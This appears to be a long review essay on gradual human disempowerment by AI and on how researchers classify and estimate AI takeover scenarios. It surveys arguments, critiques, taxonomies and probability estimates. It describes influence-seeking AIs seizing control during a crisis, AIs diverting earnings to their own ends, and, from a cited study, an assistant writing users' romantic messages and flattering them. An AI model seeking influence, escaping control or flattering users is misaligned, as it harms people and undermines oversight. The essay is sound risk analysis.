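Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

A government needs its citizens less if it doesn't depend on their taxes. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics. Many more governments could end up in this position if most of their revenue came from taxing AI companies.

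Suppose 80% of a government's revenue depends on people's work. If a quarter of all workers go on strike, the government loses 20% of its revenue and probably has to negotiate. If only 2% of its revenue depends on people's work, the same strike costs it 0.5%.

*Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that models process. It uses the oil comparison to argue that governments should introduce the tax soon, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. Many citizens there live comfortably but have little say in how their country is run, which is an example of relative disempowerment.

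Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil money may therefore do more to prevent democracy than to destroy it, which would be good news for countries that are already democratic when AI arrives. But Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their government has always depended on them. Every oil state also needs human soldiers, police and officials, which an AI-funded state might not.

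This last difference could matter more than the money. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, so a government that treats the population they come from too badly risks a coup or a revolt. Automated forces would have no families among the protesters, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grow. Human forces don't reliably protect the population, though. One reader of Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025), recalled that Belarusians filled the streets after Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election but had no effect on their rulers. Even so, Lukashenko still needs the support of thousands of armed people.

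Laws could also change if AI drafts and interprets them. Politicians would still pass them, but they might have to ask an AI what a proposed law does, and citizens might need to ask one what their rights are. Elections could continue for decades after they had lost most of their influence on government.

### How redistribution could weaken people's position

Economists tend to assume that politics will solve the problem of humans losing influence, while people who study politics may count on the economy or on culture, so nobody ends up solving it. Kulveit calls this a shell game, after the street trick in which a pea seems to be under one cup and then another. People can pass the problem along in the same way by expecting the state to correct the economy, voters to correct the state, and public debate to correct the voters.

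*Gradual Disempowerment* uses redistribution as its main example. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in tax. AI takes over her job, and the government taxes AI companies and pays her $60,000 a year. She has much more to spend than before, but the government's incentives have changed. It used to lose $15,000 a year if she stopped working or left the country, and now it would save $60,000 a year by cutting her off. Her whole income also comes from the institution she might want to protest against. The payments solve her economic problem only as long as the government keeps making them, and it now has less reason to do so.

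Other remedies have similar side effects. A government that protects people from AI propaganda gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control would help check that power, but would also make the state more vulnerable if AI had already changed what voters want. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that democracies full of unemployed citizens campaigning for a larger share might be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties.

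Some readers of the follow-up post asked why this hasn't happened already, since modern countries support many people who neither work nor pay much tax. Another reader answered that those who do work have parents, children and friends who don't. If machines did the work, they would have no such ties, although people could try to train them to care about humans.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson suggested a way to make people less dependent on regular payments. The state would give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. This would be safer than regular payments because a government can stop payments more quietly than it can confiscate property, though somebody would still have to protect the property.

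Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) explains why that is a weak point. Property rights exist because the legal system punishes thieves even when the punishment costs society far more than the theft. Ngo argues that economists usually ask what is worth doing at the margin, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant can frighten people into denouncing dissidents by occasionally executing someone for disloyalty. So a large investment account gives people little power if they could not survive a conflict with whoever runs the courts, the police and the food supply. Ngo grants that people who think like economists were right about how widely AI would spread and how much money would go into it. But he suggests that economics may work best while institutions are stable, and in these scenarios they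 may not stay stable.

### Whether the people in charge would lose power too

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how, unlike in most AI risk scenarios, people could lose influence without any AI wanting power or the AIs coordinating. Companies lobby against regulation to protect their profits, states race to develop AI because their rivals do, and some people with AI partners try to reduce the stigma around such relationships. Each AI may do what its user asks. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if researchers learn to make AI faithful, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

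Davidson disagrees. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either require unfaithful AIs or leave a small group of people in control. He accepts that most people could lose their influence, but he doesn't see how everyone could.

He starts with ownership and argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, their wages will stay close to their running costs, as in Hanson's economy, so they can save very little, and governments can tax whatever is left over. Like Bostrom, he also thinks owners could keep up by letting AI manage their investments.

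One co-author replied that the same argument would prove that companies can never grow, since competition also pushes their revenue down towards their costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build up a lasting advantage. He also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with excellent advice. Another commenter answered that such rules would keep AIs out at least as firmly as people. This seems right, and it supports Davidson, because the rules would concentrate wealth among a few human insiders. The co-author's stronger point was about risk: a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry, and without wages everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

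Davidson's other main argument resembles Shulman's about the great powers. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries, so they should be able to make a deal if truthful AI advisers warned them. They would also interact repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating. He guesses that everyone losing power to faithful AIs is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI.

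Kulveit answered that a person can keep a title and lose the power that went with it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a lot of influence over taxes and could spend the money, but today he has almost no influence over them. AIs that work for a government might likewise serve the institution, while its leaders sign what the AIs prepare. If the AIs instead obeyed the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist.

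A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up power more peacefully because they knew what could happen to them. On this view, the history of monarchy resembles a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others. The commenter thought that persuasion had helped too, since aristocrats read Voltaire, who was much wittier than the aristocracy's defenders. AIs might persuade people to give up power in the same way. But wit was scarce in Voltaire's time, and AI could make it abundant. Even if only 1% of the AIs that produce content argued for human control, they might be about as entertaining as the other 99%.

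Davidson also asked why leaders would not notice what was happening and change the AIs' instructions. Another co-author replied that they might notice and go ahead anyway. A leader could accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI would take over and do as it pleased. If some leaders made this bargain, others might have to follow to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to stop together would have to agree on how to divide the benefits. Another reply was that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but that this leaves the question of why leaders so often appoint and listen to bad advisers today.

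These replies explain how leaders could lose control despite a warning, but they don't make it seem likely. If a leader's AI is faithful and just as productive as a rival's, she can compete without promising to give it everything later. The bargain makes more sense if faithful AIs are slower or more expensive than unfaithful ones, as this co-author expects. But then the AIs that take over are not faithful. Davidson's objection therefore does not refute the claim about most people, but it greatly weakens the claim about everyone.

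Davidson tried to construct a better version. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AIs don't seek power, but they spend some of their effort on worthless projects of their own. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, so companies stop offering truthful ones. New ideologies hold that AIs deserve a growing share of the economy. In the end, even sensible investors have to use AIs that keep more than 99% of what they earn for their own purposes. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. One reason for his doubt was that the process would take years, during which millions of AI researchers could work on making AI faithful.

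He also questioned whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a faithful AI might get them more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and one remedy they propose is to give people AI delegates that argue for their interests. Such delegates would help only if governments and companies still had a reason to listen to them.

### What people already let AI decide

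Davidson expects people who keep their wealth to keep control of culture too, because AIs would produce what human customers pay for. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what customers want. He gave the example of Elon Musk, the world's richest person, whose opinions seem partly influenced by anonymous accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for a little money. Musk has more than ten million times their wealth. Davidson replied that Musk has remained exceptionally productive, and that people would own the AIs that produce culture. The co-author who had raised the pensioner's problem answered that people already produce clickbait when it pays.

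Data on people's personal use of AI give some support to Kulveit's side. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, and for those in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two of them co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

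Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risks were greater when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users seem to have sent the messages almost unchanged. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had written, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

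Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, especially after May 2025. They could not tell why, though different users may have begun to send ratings. Users gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its AI to please customers could make it worse for them. This doesn't refute Davidson, who was thinking of people who watch one another's lives over years. A thumbs-up records how someone feels right after a conversation, but companies get it much sooner than they could learn how that person's life went.

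The study measured the potential for harm and found only some cases where harm clearly followed. Letting Claude write one's love letters also does not reduce one's influence over the government. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating every lost skill as a loss of power, since people who use satellite navigation are no worse off for being unable to steer by the stars. They see teams of people and AIs as a possible link to the larger scenario. Such teams may outcompete people who work alone long before AIs can do without people. If the human members leave most judgements to the AI, important work could drift away from what people value while people still officially do it.

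A study of consumers cannot show whether companies and governments are handing over decisions too. Sharma and colleagues mention that British MPs appear to use AI to help write speeches, but an MP who does this can still decide how to vote. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, its role in making policy, and the complexity of new laws. A steady rise in the first two, with people rarely overruling the AI, would be much better evidence for their scenario than anything in the Claude conversations.

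### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out most of what people do when technology threatens them. As he reads it, every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse, the public hardly reacts, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

Workers have resisted technology that threatened their jobs before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance, partly because many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled and may be good at organising. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on AI for income or have grown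 attached to it, and radicals who want to stop it. Both sides might act on what they expect AI to become. If such expectations change society so much that they redirect AI itself, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, he calls this a social singularity.

He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government can control how companies use AI. A disaster in one place could therefore warn the others.

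Jedlička is right that a theory with only self-reinforcing loops can hardly end in anything but disaster. But resistance also has to succeed, and the Luddites lost even though they faced only human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and expect automated police and surveillance to make it much harder. Jedlička thinks they say too little about it, but he doesn't explain how people would defeat such forces. He also grants that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that rulers who crush a revolt may come out stronger. Differences between countries help only if cautious countries can keep up with the others, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say.

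People might also resist the wrong thing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments respond to visible crises, such as the collapse of an industry, while a slow, less visible loss of influence continues. Emergency payments could end the protests without restoring anyone's power to strike. This argument also weakens Davidson's suggestion that people can wait and deal with the problem as it appears, which works only if they notice it while they still have enough influence to act.

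Some readers of Kulveit's follow-up post thought vagueness was the main problem. One asked for detailed examples, like those Critch and Russell had given for companies, of how a state might look in five years and what cheap machine labour would do to a democracy. Such examples would also make it easier to judge whether Jedlička's kind of resistance could work. Kulveit thought the argument was already clear and that readers avoided it for other reasons, but Davidson had the same complaint after spending a couple of days on the paper.

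### Agreement, faithfulness and rivalry

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any agreement among AIs. When one system replaces a tax official, another a soldier and a third a novelist, people lose influence even if the three systems never communicate.

If every AI is faithful, who could still lose influence depends on whom the AIs serve. An army of machines that always obeys its government makes the government less dependent on its citizens, so most people could still lose their influence. It is much harder to see how the leaders would lose theirs. They would have to give up control knowingly, or the AIs would have to be faithful to an institution that no one controls any more.

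Without competitive pressure, companies could keep people in charge without losing customers, and countries could automate their armies slowly or not at all. This would remove much of the danger, but the oil-state problem would remain, because a ruler with no foreign rivals would still have little reason to listen to citizens who provide neither money nor soldiers. People might also keep leaving decisions to AI because it is convenient, as some of Claude's users already do.

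## How researchers have sorted the scenarios and rated their likelihood

Critch blames the production web mainly on competition, while Christiano blames it on unfaithful AIs. Researchers who classify AI risk scenarios have to take a position on such disputes when they decide which differences matter most. Christiano's Part II, in which influence-seeking systems all defect during a crisis, is a good test of these classifications because it combines features that some of them assign to separate categories.

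### Speed, number and alignment

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven scenarios by how suddenly AI improves, whether one AI or many take over, and what is wrong with the AIs' goals. They call an AI outer-misaligned if people trained it for the wrong goal, and inner-misaligned if it learned a different goal from the one it was trained for.

| Scenario | AI progress | AIs that take over | Misalignment |
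|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box", the familiar single AI | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| "Flash economy", Critch's story of three organisations | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's Part I | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's story of perfect reports | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's Part II | Gradual | Many | Inner |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

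Clarke and Martin also ranked the gradual, outer-misaligned stories by how crude the AIs' goals are. In Part I, the measures capture much of what people care about, so the AIs could hardly kill everyone without the numbers getting worse. Clarke and Martin think there is perhaps an even chance that the AIs would leave some people alone. The AIs in the production web don't seek people's approval, so extinction is the only likely ending. When the AIs' goals are cruder, people lose control earlier but see more accidents beforehand, so competition has to be stronger to explain why they carry on. Clarke and Martin add that accidents may not help people prepare, because a series of small disasters could damage the trust and institutions they need to respond.

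In this classification, competition helps explain why people use badly aligned AIs but is not one of the three main variables. That is close to Christiano's view of the production web. Critch's 2024 version, in which the AIs obey people who accept extinction, doesn't fit any row of the table. AI Impacts, by contrast, lists destructive competition as a separate scenario, in which AI strengthens the pressure to adopt whatever behavior survives best.

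Researchers at Google DeepMind published a narrower classification, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, in November 2022. Vika (2022) includes it and their literature review in a collection of the team's posts, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. The researchers sorted scenarios by the technical cause of misalignment and by the path from misalignment to disaster. One cause is specification gaming, in which an AI does what its training rewards instead of what people meant. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in other situations. Part II fits goal misgeneralisation better, because nobody intended to reward influence-seeking.

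The DeepMind team concluded that researchers might agree more than their disputes suggest, because many of the scenarios rest on similar arguments. In *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, an intern at EffiSciences criticised the team for describing the technical causes in some scenarios too crudely. The team's review covered only misaligned AI, so scenarios with obedient AIs fell outside its scope.

### Decisive and accumulative risks

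The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished two types of risk by how the disaster unfolds. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her standard example is a single superintelligence whose influence quickly reaches every part of society. An accumulative risk comes from many AI systems, each of which does limited damage in some part of society. The damage adds up and weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

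Her example, set in 2040, combines problems that might each have been manageable alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

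One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a crisis could spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic. In Part II, the explanation is that the influence-seeking systems are still there after the breakdown.

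Part II otherwise fits her accumulative type fairly well, since it involves many systems and a trigger such as a storm or a war. But the takeover is abrupt, and the AIs have goals of their own, which her 2040 example does not require. Gradual disempowerment fits poorly because, although it builds up over years, it requires no trigger or collapse, and people may get richer the whole time.

Kasirzadeh recommends managing decisive risks with central controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She thinks society needs both approaches, and that researchers should stop treating everyday harms such as disinformation as a separate subject from human extinction.

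### Seven dimensions

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) described six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and war between states, along seven dimensions. Polarity is whether the harm comes from a single agent or from several interacting. Linearity is whether the harm follows a simple chain of causes or arises from feedback between many parts. The other five concern intent, whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing, whether people or AIs act, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is a direct effect or a side effect.

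Two of the six risks are sudden and gradual loss of control. Chin classifies sudden loss as linear and caused by a single, competent AI, and gradual loss as non-linear, unintentional and involving multiple agents. Chin also traces a path from hazard to harm for each risk. In gradual loss, AIs with general abilities displace human workers, and people can no longer afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. Few people would want to block this path at the start, because they want capable AIs, so most of the protection has to come later, from how society uses AI and provides for the people it displaces.

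Part II fits both categories. It involves many agents and a cascade, like gradual loss, but competent AIs take control abruptly, like sudden loss. Chin's historical examples also combine features of both categories. The example of sudden loss is the 1973 military coup in Chile, which many officers carried out together. The example of gradual loss is the flash crash of 2010, which took minutes, although automated trading had spread over years.

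Kasirzadeh and Chin both pair sudden disasters with one AI and gradual ones with many. Clarke and Martin treat speed and the number of AIs separately, but by speed they mean how suddenly AI improves, not how suddenly people lose control. Part II is slow by their definition, even though the takeover itself might take only days. So two researchers who disagree about whether a "fast" or a "slow" disaster is more likely may mean different things by those words.

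Another common distinction is between misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which AIs do harm of their own accord. Richard Ngo argued in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, that the distinction isn't useful and that researchers should drop it. Critch's 2024 scenario supports his view because it fits neither category well. Its AIs are obedient, and many of the people they obey put up with extinction rather than seek it.

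### The survey of 75 researchers

Earlier surveys had mostly asked whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not how. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, in a survey from 2012–2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the risk at around 20%, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. In a later survey by AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher put the risk of extinction at 5–10%.

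Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked about particular scenarios in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied, or 56%. The researchers had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They then said how likely each of these was to have been the cause:

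- a single hostile AI that quickly takes over the world, which the survey called "Superintelligence"
- influence-seeking systems, as in Christiano's Part II
- AIs that pursue easily measured goals, as in Part I
- a war that developments in AI made worse
- deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war
- anything else

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "anything else". But respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more. For the single hostile AI, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher.

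The researchers' estimates differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. That is between a third and two thirds of the roughly 28 points that would have resulted if they had split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of a different answer. They also weren't very sure of their estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

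On average, the researchers gave the single hostile AI 16%, Part II 16% and Part I 18%. Together, the two scenarios with many AIs received about twice as much as the one with a single AI. Somebody who saw a 1% chance of catastrophe and somebody who saw a 90% chance could have given identical answers, so these percentages don't show that the researchers thought any of the scenarios likely in absolute terms.

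The survey was also limited to people who had chosen to work on AI risk, and 44% of those invited did not reply. The scenarios overlap, and the survey's authors called their numbers only "signposts" when discussing the results (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*). They also confirmed that one question covered catastrophes from both too much and too little use of AI, which the instructions should have explained. Critch's production web and gradual disempowerment were not on the list because they came out later. Anyone who already had something similar in mind would probably have chosen "anything else", which got the highest median.

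### Critch's estimates

In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that cultures would give up control until people died out, and "at most around a ~3% chance" of a "world takeover" by a single power. Both figures were well below what he had believed about three years earlier, because researchers now discussed the dangers more openly and governments were pressuring technology companies.

His estimates from October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, are much higher. He gave about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AIs with general human-level abilities and die out as a result. He saw "an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth" and die out from pollution, lack of resources or war. That leaves a 15% chance of survival. He expected most of the sudden risk to fall before 2030 and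 most of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

Because the 50% is in addition to the risk from the first stage, he considers the later period more dangerous than that figure suggests. If humanity survives the first stage in 65 cases out of 100 and dies out later in 50 of those 65, its risk of dying out after surviving the first stage is about 77%.

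A reader asked whether the two dangers could be separated, since AI capable enough to kill everyone suddenly might leave no time for a gradual decline. Critch replied that if everyone were dead by 2035, sudden loss of control would be the most likely reason. His split between the two therefore depends heavily on how fast he expects AI to change the economy.

### Christiano's estimates

Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AIs that people build and 7% for smarter AIs that those AIs build later. He thought there was a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and only 11 of those 20 points came from a takeover. The chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years was 46%:

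$$22\%\ \text{(takeover)} + 9\%\ \text{(most people die for other reasons)} + 15\%\ \text{(other mistakes)} = 46\%.$$

The other mistakes include permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy. More than half of the total therefore involves no takeover. He defined a takeover as a world governed by AIs that do not share people's values or care much about helping them. That could happen suddenly or gradually, and the numbers do not separate the two.

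Christiano warned readers not to take the figures too seriously, since they had half a significant figure and he might say 33% one day and 66% another. One commenter gave similar estimates but added a 33% chance that events would not fit any of the categories. "Anything else" also scored high in the survey.

In November 2026, Christiano warned of a "high risk" of takeover within three years. He gave no number, so it is unclear exactly how far he has moved from his old estimate of 22%. That estimate did not depend on when powerful AI would arrive, so the three-year period at least suggests that he now thinks the danger is close.

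### Whether opinion has moved away from a single AI

In the 2021 survey, 69% of the researchers said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since their first year in the field. Carlier and colleagues warned that these researchers may not have found the scenario less plausible, and might only have come to expect something else to happen first. A scenario's share of the total risk can also fall while its probability rises. Suppose someone once saw a 10% chance of catastrophe, all of it from a single AI, and now sees a 30% chance, with 12 points from a single AI. The single AI's share has dropped from 100% to 40%, but the risk from it has risen from 10% to 12%.

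Since then, Critch has raised his estimates for both kinds of danger, and more steeply for the sudden kind. In 2021 he considered gradual loss of control at least three times as likely as a takeover by a single power. In 2024 he considered it only 1.4 times as likely as sudden loss of control. The comparison is rough, because losing control of one early AI is not quite the same as a single power taking over the world. Christiano's view has also moved closer to the older scenario, because he now expects faster progress than he did in 2019.

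Gradual loss of control has become a standard category. Chin included sudden loss because the leading AI companies already test their models for abilities that could lead to it, and gradual loss partly because more people now consider it a credible threat. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote in an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) that the kind of outcome the work describes "could be more likely than not", and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Others, including Davidson, still doubt that everyone could lose power this way.

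So both worries seem to have grown, at least among the few people who publish their estimates. Most of them have spent years on one of the scenarios, so they may not be typical of the field. A repeat of the 2021 survey that included gradual disempowerment and asked for absolute probabilities as well as shares would give a much better answer.
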